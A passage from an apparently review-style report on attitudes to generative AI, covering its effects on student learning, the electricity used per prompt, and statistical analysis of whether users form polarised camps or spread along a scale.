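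Students can misjudge both their own ability and the benefits of AI. In a study by Contractor and Reyes, students without access to AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 points on average. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0, close to the measured 3.9.

The learning trials fit the balanced stance best, because they support using AI for explanations and hints but doing the work oneself when the aim is to learn how. They also give people who worry about losing their skills good reason not to ask AI for finished answers. The effects of years of use on people's abilities are still unknown. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage data show what people do with AI but not what they can do without it, while the trials cover only narrow groups and settings.

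### How much electricity a prompt uses

A single figure for energy use can mislead because prompts differ so much. In August 2025 Google Cloud put the electricity for a median text prompt to Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours, less than a television uses in nine seconds. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models. Both companies sell AI, but their estimates are close. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the models.

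By Microsoft's figure, a student who asks 20 short questions a day uses about 2.3 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to boil a full kettle roughly a dozen times. Stopping would barely reduce her electricity footprint.

Longer tasks use far more energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 3.91 watt-hours for a query in which the model produces 15 times as much text as usual, for example to reason through a problem. If 10% of a billion daily queries were that long, total energy demand would more than double. Energy use also varies by model. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models that did well on a hard maths test used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending partly on the hardware.

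According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. A task that uses 300 times as much as one of the student's questions would use as much electricity as 15 days of her questions. Agents also process much more text than a chatbot usually does. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that they have raised the median prompt length from about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 68,000.

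The energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, but total demand keeps rising because more people use AI and use it for heavier tasks. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World, an energy-industry site. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use grew by 17% that year, while total world electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA estimates that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and expects their share to reach about 3% by 2030. These totals include ordinary computing, such as email and video streaming, as well as AI.

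Text questions account for little of the electricity data centres use. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of data centres' total. This supports endorsers' position on short questions. The environmental objection to generating videos or leaving agents running for hours is much stronger.

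### Disagreements that better models would not end

One way to tell a factual objection from a moral one is to ask what would change the person's mind. If a chatbot never made mistakes, saved everyone hours and used almost no electricity, a scientist who had given up on AI because it invented functions would probably start using it again. The artists who called training on their work theft would object just as much as before.

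Better results wouldn't satisfy everyone who takes pride in their own work, either. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had AI do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. That is a good reason to use AI for anyone who mainly wants a better essay, but not for the academic who wants everything under her name to be her own work.

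Disputes about fairness are partly factual. The same trial suggests that students can get higher marks for work they haven't done, as one student complained in the HEPI survey. The students who had delegated their essays lost their advantage a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. About 42% of the students in the HEPI survey agreed that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, and better models could make the problem worse. Researchers can measure how much AI raises marks, but whether a university should ban AI, give everyone the same tools or move its exams into a hall depends on what it thinks marks are for.

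People who agree on the facts can still weigh them differently. A programmer who will use a library only once may not mind learning little about it, while a medical student who learns little about diagnosis puts future patients at risk. The scientist who told O'Brien and colleagues that the damage wasn't worth the time saved was estimating both and judging one against the other. METR's trials provide evidence about the time saved, and the IEA's figures about part of the damage, but the scientist still has to decide how much damage is acceptable to save an hour.

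## Are users divided into camps or spread along a scale?

Reports on AI use often describe users as polarised. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), the summary page for HEPI's survey, describes "a somewhat polarised AI landscape" among British undergraduates. News coverage used stronger wording. Times Higher Education's *‘Near universal’ student AI use leading to ‘polarised views’* (2026) omits "somewhat", and the headline of The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* says their experiences "couldn't be more divided".

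Researchers usually call a group polarised when many of its members are near each extreme and few are in between, though in everyday speech the word may just mean that people disagree. The difference matters to a university writing its rules. If students formed two camps, any single policy would anger about half of them, but if most are in the middle, a moderate policy could suit the majority.

HEPI bases part of its case on the contrast between two students. One said that AI summaries left more time for critical analysis, and the other wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." In the comments under the summary, a reader said a colleague thought the first "just sounds like a fancy version of the second", and Stephenson replied that this was a good challenge. The two students may be doing much the same thing and judging it differently. A survey of 1,054 people will also nearly always contain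 two opposite comments, even if such views are rare.

### Disagreement without polarisation

Stephenson and Armstrong asked students how generative AI had affected their experience of university. Of those students, 9% said their experience was significantly better, 40% somewhat better, 35% not significantly affected, 13% somewhat worse and 3% significantly worse. On a scale from +2 (significantly better) to −2 (significantly worse), the average is 0.39, slightly above "no significant impact".

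Variance measures how widely the answers spread around that average. It is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. The squared scores average 1.01 (0.09 × 4 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.13 × 1 + 0.03 × 4), and subtracting 0.39², or 0.15, leaves 0.86. The variance would be 0 if every student had given the same answer, 2 if a fifth had given each answer, and 4, the highest possible value, if half had chosen each extreme.

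If two students are picked at random, there is a 31% chance that they gave the same answer and a 16% chance that one said AI had made things better and the other said worse. The chance that they chose opposite extremes is about 0.5%, compared with 50% in a perfectly polarised student body.

Stephenson and Armstrong base their claim on three other questions, on which the two sides were almost equal in size. The table gives the variance for all four questions.

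| Question | Answers, from one end to the other | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on student experience (significantly better to significantly worse) | 9%, 40%, 35%, 13%, 3% | 0.86 |
| Effect on loneliness (significantly less to significantly more lonely) | 4%, 17%, 59%, 15%, 5% | 0.68 |
| Sources used (mostly AI to mostly traditional) | 8%, 29%, 29%, 21%, 13% | 1.34 |
| "My institution encourages me to use generative AI" (strongly agree to strongly disagree) | 11%, 26%, 27%, 24%, 12% | 1.42 |
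| *An even spread* | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 2 |
| *Two equal camps at the extremes* | 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 4 |

Two sides can be equal in size without being far apart. Answers to the loneliness question are almost evenly balanced but have the smallest variance in the table, because most students said AI made no difference. Answers to the encouragement question also became more balanced between 2025 and 2026, as the share of students who felt encouraged rose from 28% to 37% and the share who did not feel encouraged fell from 40% to 36%. The variance rose only slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.4. That question is mostly about universities, so two students with the same opinion of AI could give opposite answers because their universities have different policies.

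Variance can be low even when students form two camps, if the camps aren't extreme. If half the students had said "somewhat better" and the other half "somewhat worse", they would form two camps, but the variance would be only 1. The shape of the answers is therefore worth checking too. Two camps would produce two peaks with a dip between them, and none of HEPI's four questions shows that pattern. The students disagree, in some cases quite a lot, but they are not polarised on these questions.

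American students show a similar, fairly even spread from abstainers to daily users, with no gap in the middle. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 634 students at Middlebury College, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. During the semester, about 17% didn't use AI at all, 24% used it a few times, 22% a few times a month, 26% a few times a week and 11% almost daily.

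The Middlebury students' written comments sound more divided. Some described AI as a tutor they could call on after office hours, while others used it to get through routine assignments when they were overwhelmed. Some thought blanket bans didn't work, and others thought bans were unfair to students who obeyed them. But many wanted much the same policy, allowing uses that help students learn and restricting uses that replace learning, though they disagreed about which uses belonged in each group.

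The same students' answers also depended on the rules. 52.5% said they would be likely to use AI if a class allowed it freely, but only 13.3% said so if the class banned it. At least 39% of the students therefore changed their answer with the policy, so they can't belong to a camp that always uses AI or one that never does. Some may have exaggerated their obedience because they rated all the policies side by side.

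### What one question can hide

HEPI's question about student experience records only an overall verdict, so it can't distinguish ambivalent students from indifferent ones. A student who saves hours with AI but fears a false accusation could be among the 35% who chose "no significant impact".

The choice of question also affects how divided people look. Kernohan's *Are students really that keen on generative AI?* describes a YouGov poll of 1,027 students in which 93% thought it unacceptable to create assessed work with generative AI, and 82% thought it unacceptable to create even part of it that way. Students look nearly unanimous in that poll but close to evenly split in HEPI's survey, where 58% ticked having concepts explained as acceptable for assessed work.

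Answers to a single question can't show whether people take the same side on other questions. Suppose that 16% of students think AI has made university worse, 20% feel lonelier because of it and 23% worry about its effect on the environment. These students form a small camp with a consistent outlook if they are mostly the same people, but not if most of them have only one of these complaints. To find out, researchers have to look at each person's answers together, often with cluster analysis.

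### How cluster analysis finds groups

In k-means, a common version of cluster analysis, the researcher first chooses how many groups to make. If the choice is three, the computer places three starting points among the students' scores and assigns each student to the nearest point. It then moves each point to the average of its students' scores and reassigns everyone, repeating these steps until no student changes group.

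The procedure returns three groups even if the students don't fall into distinct groups. If 900 students had attitude scores spread evenly from 1 to 5, k-means would split them at about 2.3 and 3.7, into groups averaging 1.7, 3.0 and 4.3. A researcher might call these groups critics, moderates and enthusiasts. But a "critic" who scored 2.3 would have far more in common with a "moderate" who scored 2.4 than with a critic who scored 1.

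The usual statistics wouldn't reveal the problem. The three groups would differ significantly in attitude because the computer sorted the students by attitude, and they would account for 89% of the variance in the scores. A high percentage shows that the groups summarise the data well, but not that there are natural gaps between them.

Comparing the groups on several questions gives better evidence. If the groups rank in the same order on every question, they are probably just sections of a single scale. If the order changes from question to question, people may differ in kind as well as degree. It also helps to check whether the groups differ on something the researchers didn't use to form them.

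### Three groups on one scale

Valero-Ancco and Lujano-Ortega used a different procedure, Ward's method, on the answers of 438 Peruvian education students. It starts with each student in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. They stopped at three groups, which they called enthusiastic, moderate, and critical or disconnected.

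The group averages, printed to three decimal places, exactly fit groups of 44 enthusiasts (10%), 220 moderates (50%) and 174 critics (40%).

| Statement | Enthusiastic | Moderate | "Critical or disconnected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT complements my study methods | 4.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| It has saved me time in academic tasks | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| I intend to continue using it for my studies | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
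| I would like to explore more of its functions | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

All 44 enthusiasts must have ticked "strongly agree" on continuing, because their average is exactly 5. The supposed critics were neutral about continuing and much else, with averages slightly above the midpoint on ten of the questionnaire's twelve statements. Their highest average, 3.3, was for wanting to explore more of ChatGPT's functions, which fits poorly with the researchers' description of the group as having a negative view of the tool. Any real critics would be in this group, but its averages don't reveal them.

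The three groups also come in the same order on all twelve statements, as they would if the researchers had cut one scale into sections. Some students may not have read the statements closely. All twelve were favourable to ChatGPT, so anyone who ticked the same box every time would look like a consistent enthusiast or a consistent neutral. Four of the neutral group's twelve averages are identical to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a sign of students doing this.

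The students volunteered through a link sent by WhatsApp or email, and Valero-Ancco and Lujano-Ortega acknowledge that people who like digital tools may have been more willing to respond. Strong critics could therefore be more common among Peruvian students than in this sample. Of those surveyed, though, 10% were very enthusiastic about ChatGPT, and no group clearly rejected it.

Moderate views also dominate in *A profile analysis of pre-service teachers' AI acceptance* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 453 trainee teachers in China. More than half (54.3%) were "cautious supporters", and 9.9% were "pragmatic adopters". The two groups with the most definite labels, "high acceptors" (19.2%) and "skeptics" (16.6%), together made up just over a third of the sample. All four groups, including the high acceptors, were concerned about technological aspects of AI.

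### Groups that differ in kind

Some groups don't fit on a single scale. For *The GenAI divide among university students*, Beckman, Apps and colleagues surveyed 194 students at an Australian university in March and April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Many course coordinators refused to let them recruit students for fear of alerting the students to ChatGPT. The method is still instructive, though the results are now dated.

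The researchers used k-means to group students by their ratings of their own skill with digital technology in general and with AI, each scored from 0 to 12. They tried two, three and four groups and settled on three, acknowledging that this choice "is often subjective".

| Group | Students | Digital skill | AI skill | Planned to use ChatGPT that semester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 41 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 17% |
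| Cautious | 96 | 11.3 | 2.7 | 6% |
| Enthusiastic | 57 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 58% |

The last column covers only the students who answered open-ended questions. It is the most useful part of the table because the researchers did not use students' plans to form the groups. If students lay on a single scale from technophobe to technophile, the cautious group should have been keener than the novices to use ChatGPT. The cautious group was less keen, but only five novices and four cautious students planned to use it, so the gap could be due to chance. The difference between the enthusiasts and everyone else is much less likely to be.

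The labels are still misleading, because they describe attitudes but the researchers grouped students by self-rated skill. A third of the "enthusiastic" students who answered (15 of 45) did not intend to use ChatGPT that semester. Some saw no use for it in their courses, and others thought using it would count as misconduct.

Latent class analysis offers a more formal way to choose the number of groups. It assumes that each person belongs to an unseen class, which determines how likely they are to give each answer. People in one class might have a 90% chance of saying they worry about privacy, and people in another a 20% chance. Researchers fit the model with one class, then two, and so on, each time finding the probabilities that make the actual answers most likely. Adding classes nearly always improves the fit, so they compare the results using criteria that penalise extra classes. Unlike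 k-means with three groups, this method can lead researchers to conclude that there is only one class.

The criteria for choosing the number of classes don't always agree. In *Artificial intelligence in higher education*, Mah and Groß (2024) asked 122 German academics in late 2023 and early 2024 about the benefits and challenges of AI in teaching, and found four classes among them. Four classes scored best on one criterion, but two scored best on another and five on a third. Mah and Groß also cite a statistical test as showing that four classes were significantly better than three. But they report a p-value of 0.76, and results normally count as significant only below 0.05, so the test doesn't support their choice.

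The reported averages for each class match those for the whole sample only after adding one point, so they are one point too low for the stated scale of 1 to 5. The table includes this correction and gives one average across the benefits and another across the challenges.

| Class | Share | Agreement with benefits | Agreement with challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.5% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Critical | 27.3% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
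| Critically reflected | 33.9% | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Neutral | 5.3% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The "critically reflected" academics saw at least as many challenges as the critics and slightly more benefits than the optimists. They do not fit sensibly on a single scale from "against AI" to "for AI". The exact number of classes is doubtful, but the pattern supports measuring favourable and unfavourable views separately.

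The "critical" academics were again close to the middle of the scale. The "neutral" class had only six people, who strongly disagreed with most of the benefits and most of the challenges. The label doesn't fit those answers, and they may have ticked the first box in every row. Mah and Groß recruited through newsletters and events on digital teaching, so academics with no interest in AI were unlikely to take part.

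Students may fall into distinct groups by what they want from AI, as well as differing in how much they approve of it. Hugerth and Hugerth (2026), in *Seeking knowledge or efficiency*, apply latent class analysis to students' AI use, and their title suggests a contrast between these two aims. A student who wants to understand a topic and one who wants to finish quickly could both use AI heavily and rate the same chatbot equally highly.

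### When the questions create the camps

Researchers can also create groups by combining answers to two questions. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2026) used answers from 156 students, mostly in North America, Europe and Australia, on whether they should use generative AI in their assignments and whether lecturers should use it to grade them.

| | Lecturers should use AI for grading | Lecturers should not |
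|---|---|---|
| **Students should use AI in assignments** | 30.8% | 25.6% |
| **Students should not** | 6.4% | 37.2% |

About a third of the students supported both uses and more than a third opposed both, which the researchers describe as polarisation. But the students could answer only "should" or "should not", so nobody could appear in the middle. A student who was 51% in favour had to give the same answer as a passionate supporter. If HEPI had offered its students only "better" and "worse", the 35% who saw no significant impact would also have had to pick a side.

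There is some evidence, though, that people who approve of one use of AI tend to approve of others. If students' answers to the two questions had been unrelated, about 21% would have supported both uses and 27% would have opposed both. The actual figures were each roughly ten percentage points higher. Still, a quarter of the students wanted AI for themselves but not for the people marking their work.

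A survey of 511 Saudi university students in April and May 2024 produced the opposite result. In *AI chatbots for health information-seeking and self-diagnosis among Saudi university students* (Alzghaibi and Alfuraydan, 2026), a latent class analysis put 95.7% of the students in one class. The other 22 didn't differ from the rest in gender, in whether they used AI or on any of the attitude ratings. The researchers concluded that students' attitudes were broadly alike.

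The attitude ratings suggest the opposite. When students rated whether they preferred chatbots to search engines for health information, 21% strongly disagreed, 11% disagreed, 25% were neutral, 22% agreed and 22% strongly agreed. The variance is about 2.0, as large as if answers were spread evenly across the five options, and well above that of any of HEPI's four results.

Both findings can be true because they come from different questions. The latent class analysis used 30 tick-box items about how students used health chatbots, what worried them and which features they wanted, and left out the ratings. It also identifies groups by finding answers that tend to go together. If students who tick "privacy" are no more likely than others to tick "misleading advice", and the same is true of the other items, the analysis will find no separate groups, however much students disagree about each item.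 A single class therefore means that students don't divide into camps, though they may still disagree. The survey was about health, so it is only indirect evidence on study and work.

Together, these studies fit a spread of attitudes better than two camps. Most participants hold moderate views, and the supposed critics are often neutral. But a single scale is too simple, because some people see both large benefits and serious problems.

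### Who answers the survey

The size of any camp of refusers depends heavily on the survey. In HEPI's survey, only 5% of British undergraduates had not used AI in any way that academic year. In the Edinburgh Napier survey of more than 6,000 students at seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland, 32% did not use AI in their studies, according to Times Higher Education. Both surveys are large enough that chance can't explain the gap.

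In *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…*, an earlier preview based on over 7,000 responses, Gow and Illingworth (2026) put non-users at 30% and contrast this with HEPI's figure of 92% using AI in 2025. They also use the term "conscientious objectors" and argue that the media are wrong to claim that everyone uses AI.

HEPI's broad definition of AI and its long list of specific uses explain part of the gap. The definition can't explain all of it, because nearly as many of the students HEPI surveyed reported using generative AI in the stricter sense.

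The results probably also depend on who chose to answer. If the true share of non-users at the seven universities were 5%, non-users would have to have been about nine times as likely as users to answer the Edinburgh Napier survey. That is hard to believe, even if people who dislike AI are keen to say so. A true share of 15% is easier to reconcile with both results. Non-users would then have been nearly three times as likely as users to answer the Edinburgh Napier survey, and about a third as likely to answer HEPI's. The 15% figure is only an illustration, but the two surveys could disagree this much without either being wildly wrong. The larger sample isn't necessarily more accurate, because adding respondents doesn't remove a bias in who responds.

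Two surveys at Middlebury gave similar results. The student newspaper ran its own survey a few months after Contractor and Reyes, with different wording and a higher response rate (37% against 27%). It found that 85.2% of students used AI in their classes, close to Contractor and Reyes's 82.7%. The agreement is reassuring, although both surveys relied on volunteers and could have missed the same sort of student.

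Some of the Edinburgh Napier non-users may not be conscientious objectors, and some users share the objections. Over half of all respondents said that ethical and environmental concerns discouraged them from using generative AI. Since 30% were non-users, at least a fifth of all respondents must have had these concerns and used AI anyway. Among users, 51% had a negative view of AI's accuracy, while 76% were confident they could write a prompt that got the result they wanted.

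Surveys of students also leave out many of the people most likely to refuse. Gottfried and colleagues' figures imply that about a fifth of all American adults don't use chatbots and are "not at all likely" to start within a year, compared with 24% who use them every day. These two groups are the closest to opposing camps in the evidence, though daily users aren't necessarily enthusiasts, and more than half of adults belong to neither.

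### Comments and conversations

The balance of opinion can change even within one university. *Methodological Variation in Studying Staff and Student Perceptions of AI* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) draws on written comments from staff and students at Ulster University in Northern Ireland, and on three focus groups with 11 people in total. Some of the comments came from an optional box at the end of a questionnaire, and others from an online noticeboard where people could reply to one another.

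Researchers scored each written comment by hand as negative (130), neutral (182) or positive (142). Neutral comments were the largest group, and the other two were similar in size. The comments probably make opinion at the university look more divided than it is, because people with little to say about AI were presumably more likely to leave the comment box blank. The researchers used comments from 292 people, while another 456 filled in the questionnaire but wrote no comment.

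A comment scored as neutral can also contain strong views. One geography student disliked AI text generators on ethical grounds and expected them to lower the quality of work, but was excited about using AI to make maps. The researchers scored the student's comment as neutral, while the software they were testing scored it as negative. Neither score shows that the student rejected one kind of AI and welcomed another.

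The written comments showed no clear difference between staff and students. In the focus groups, software labelled each remark as supporting AI, opposing it or neutral. By this measure staff seemed more negative, with very few of their remarks labelled as supportive. But when the researchers read the same transcripts for themes, they found that support staff had positive attitudes and teaching staff had mixed ones. The results can differ because people don't always praise a tool they like. A member of staff who explains how she uses ChatGPT to research a press release may be an enthusiast, but the software could easily label every sentence of her explanation as neutral.

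## How experience changes the stance

People who use generative AI tend to like it far more than people who never use it, and this is among the strongest patterns in research on attitudes to AI. Using it probably does sometimes improve people's opinion of it, but a survey could show the same pattern even if nobody had ever changed their mind.

### Daily users and non-users

The clearest figures come from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), which reports on an online survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, conducted in February and March 2026. Gallup recruits its panel of adults at random and reached the 14- to 18-year-olds through parents on the panel. It puts the margin of error for the whole sample at 3.6 percentage points. Of the respondents, 22% used AI daily, 29% weekly, 11% monthly, 20% once every few months and 19% never.

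The table gives the share of respondents who agreed that AI makes them feel each emotion. The figures for people who use AI less than daily are estimates based on the other 2026 figures and the size of each group. The 2025 figures are from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

| Feeling | Daily users | Less frequent users (estimate) | Never use AI | Everyone, 2026 | Everyone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
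| Curious | 69% | 48% | 28% | 49% | – |
| Excited | 44% | 20% | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 16% | 2% | 18% | 27% |
| Anxious | 28% | 41% | 60% | 42% | Similar |
| Angry | 18% | 27% | 59% | 31% | 22% |

The gaps between daily users and non-users are much too wide to be due to chance. Most non-users also have definite feelings about AI.

Daily users have become less enthusiastic, though. The share who felt excited fell by 18 points in a year, to about 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points. Their anger hardly changed, so most of the overall rise in anger must have come from people who use AI less often or never. If daily users' anger stayed level, everyone else's rose by 11 or 12 points.

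Young people used AI about as often as they had a year earlier. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that this shows a "reticent acceptance that this technology is here to stay". He suggested that young people are angry because AI threatens entry-level jobs, and pointed out that the oldest of them are the angriest. Among young people with jobs, 48% thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% in 2025.

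The share of young people who thought that AI helps them work faster also fell, from 66% to 56%. The tools improved over that year, so worse performance probably doesn't explain the drop. Some users may have expected more improvement than they got.

Computing students in the Netherlands who use AI more also tend to have warmer attitudes towards it. Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues surveyed 410 students at 23 high schools, vocational colleges and universities for *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025). College and university students who used AI more were generally more optimistic, excited and grateful, and less sceptical and worried. High-school students who used it more for working with text were also more excited, but worried more about relying on it too much.

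The researchers asked whether students' attitudes had changed over time, and 318 gave a clear answer. Most high-school students said no. About half of the college and university students said yes, and more of them had become negative than positive.

Two university students reacted in opposite ways as AI improved. One had thought it "useless and bad" at first but came round. The other wrote that the rapid improvement "makes me feel like I'm studying in a risky field". Both were relying on memory and may have misremembered their earlier views. Still, their answers show that a better chatbot can make some users like AI less.

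### Four explanations for the gap

Using AI may lead people to approve of it. *In-class AI usage and university students' attitudes* bases this idea on self-perception theory, in which people work out their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do. A student who asks a chatbot for help in every class may conclude that she approves of it. Practice can also make the tool less intimidating. The effect should be strongest in students who started with no clear view.

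*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 posts on the discussion site Reddit and found that personal experience was the most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting generative AI.

Approval may also lead to use, since people who like the idea of a chatbot have more reason to open one. Use and approval can then reinforce each other. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* followed Chinese design students over 14 days of teaching. After a day of using AI more than usual, students were more confident in their learning (0.043), and after an unusually confident day, they used AI more (0.059). Both links are tiny, and confidence in one's studies is different from approval of AI, but they show why there may be no single answer to whether use or approval comes first.

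Another possibility is that disappointed users leave. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot, and those who dislike it are much more likely to quit.

| Opinion of the chatbot | Tried it | Quit | Still use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like it | 400 | 20 (5%) | 380 |
| Neutral | 300 | 60 (20%) | 240 |
| Dislike it | 300 | 210 (70%) | 90 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **290** | **710** |

At first, 40% of users like the chatbot. After some of them quit, 54% of the remaining users like it, compared with 7% of those who left. A survey would then find a gap of 47 percentage points between users and former users, even though nobody had changed their mind. This gap is wider than the 40-point gap in excitement that Gallup found between daily users and non-users.

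Finally, another factor, such as parents' own use of AI, may affect both use and approval. Gallup found that schoolchildren used AI much more if their parents did. Parents who use AI every day may pass on the habit and their good opinion of it.

Researchers can adjust for factors like this if they measured them. In *Sociodemographic factors, anxiety and attitudes toward generative artificial intelligence among nurses*, nurses with experience of AI scored 0.29 points higher on positive attitudes than those without, after adjustment for age, gender, internet use and several other factors. The adjusted factors can't explain the whole gap, but a lasting fondness for gadgets still might. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) makes the same point about its analysis of Pew data. A single survey can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of people's earlier attitudes.

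When disappointed users leave, approval rises among the remaining users, but the average across everybody stays the same. In the example, 40% of the 1,000 people like the chatbot both before and after the disappointed users leave. Excitement in Gallup's survey fell by 14 points across the whole age group, so departures alone can't explain the drop, and many young people must have become less excited.

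More use hasn't brought more trust in the wider population. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share of Americans who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27% between two Quinnipiac University polls. Trust stayed flat, with only 21% trusting AI's information most of the time or almost always. If use reliably led to trust, the new users should have raised that figure a little. Bad news about AI may have cancelled out the effect, or the new users may have had little choice about using it.

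### People who know little about AI

Most people seem to expect those who know little about AI to be hostile to it, which would be natural if non-users are the most hostile. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports four polls in which between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI want to use it more.

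The researchers found the opposite. In one of their seven studies, they gave 234 undergraduates a 25-question test on AI. The students then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with 20 correct answers would rate their use about half a point lower than one with 10.

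Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that this awe attracts them. In a study of 1,000 adults, those who knew less were more afraid of AI's effect on humanity and thought it less capable, but were still very slightly more open to using it, by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale for a typical difference in knowledge.

The type of task also matters. People who knew less about AI were keener on using it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while those who knew more were keener on using it for tasks that don't.

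The findings on knowledge and on use can both be true because knowing about AI is different from using it. Someone can talk to ChatGPT every day without knowing how it works, while a computer scientist can refuse to touch it. Suppose that 60% of both well-informed and poorly informed people use AI, with these levels of approval:

| | Users who approve | Non-users who approve | All who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
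| **Poorly informed** | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| **Well informed** | 60% | 10% | 40% |

Assuming equal numbers of users and non-users, 65% of users approve of AI, compared with 15% of non-users. Yet poorly informed people approve of it more than well-informed people do. Savoldi and colleagues' survey of Italians, described earlier, similarly found that non-users who lacked knowledge were more willing to start using it than those who had deliberately stayed away.

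The questions also differ. Gallup asked how AI makes people feel, while most of Tully and colleagues' studies asked about willingness to use it. People who know little about AI may be both frightened of it and willing to use it.

The link between knowledge and use is also weakest for chatbots. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed one of the seven studies, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. Tully and colleagues had averaged the five answers, but Inouzhe Valdes separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four (image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps).

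People who knew more were clearly less likely to have tried the other four tools. In the model, the chance of never having used a given one of these tools was 50% for people with very low scores on the knowledge test and 82% for people with very high scores. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could easily be random. This link became clearer when Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's adjustments, so it may be real but small.

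Asking people how much they know about AI gives a very different result from testing them. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, those who gave their own AI literacy a higher rating trusted AI much more (0.69). The students Hu studied in China showed the same pattern. People who trust a chatbot may overestimate how well they understand it, or people who actually understand it may trust it more in China than in the other samples.

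### What happens when people try it

A single conversation with AI seems to change people's attitudes very little. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, participants talked to a chatbot that offered support, and the researchers told half of them that it was a person. Among those who knew it was AI, positive attitudes to AI in general averaged 3.50 before the chat and 3.48 after.

Repeated use more clearly affects what people think of the chatbot itself. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every experimental group rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. But people can come to like one chatbot without thinking better of AI in general.

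Courses have produced mixed results:

- In *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, the attitudes of 34 trainee teachers rose from 3.36 to 3.83 after a course in which they used AI.
- In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, the share of doctors who thought that AI, used well, was more than 80% accurate nearly tripled after training. They also became more willing to use it.
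- In *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents*, a course for hospital staff made no clear difference to attitudes. The staff had volunteered and already averaged 4.29 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Even so, 21.9% of those who commented on the course mentioned less fear or more confidence as their main gain.

A course also has a teacher, who may be enthusiastic and whom students may want to please. Comparing the same people before and after the course can't separate the teacher's influence from the experience of using AI. The hospital course also shows how selection can hide an effect, since the people whose attitudes had the most room to improve were the least likely to sign up.

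A comparison group helps with the first problem. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults from an experiment in summer 2024. The original researchers had told 69 of them to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, in situations such as managing stress or talking through personal struggles. The other 45 had used AI as they normally would.

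A year later, positive attitudes averaged 3.71 out of 5 among those who had used the chatbot daily and 3.55 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Negative attitudes were also similar in the two groups. The sample was so small that the true effect on positive attitudes could be anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly half a point, so the experiment rules out only a large change.

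### The same people a year later

Attitudes did change in the two groups taken together.

| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |

Over the last year, people's positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened. A single scale from "against AI" to "for AI" would have missed most of this, because the gap between the positive and negative scores barely changed (0.39 at the start and 0.48 at the end). These people seem to have become more indifferent to AI. They also reported depending on it slightly more, though still not much.

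This resembles what happened to Gallup's daily users, who lost much of their excitement without becoming angrier or giving AI up. The finding is weaker evidence about people who strongly dislike AI, since they were unlikely to volunteer for five weeks of conversations with a chatbot.

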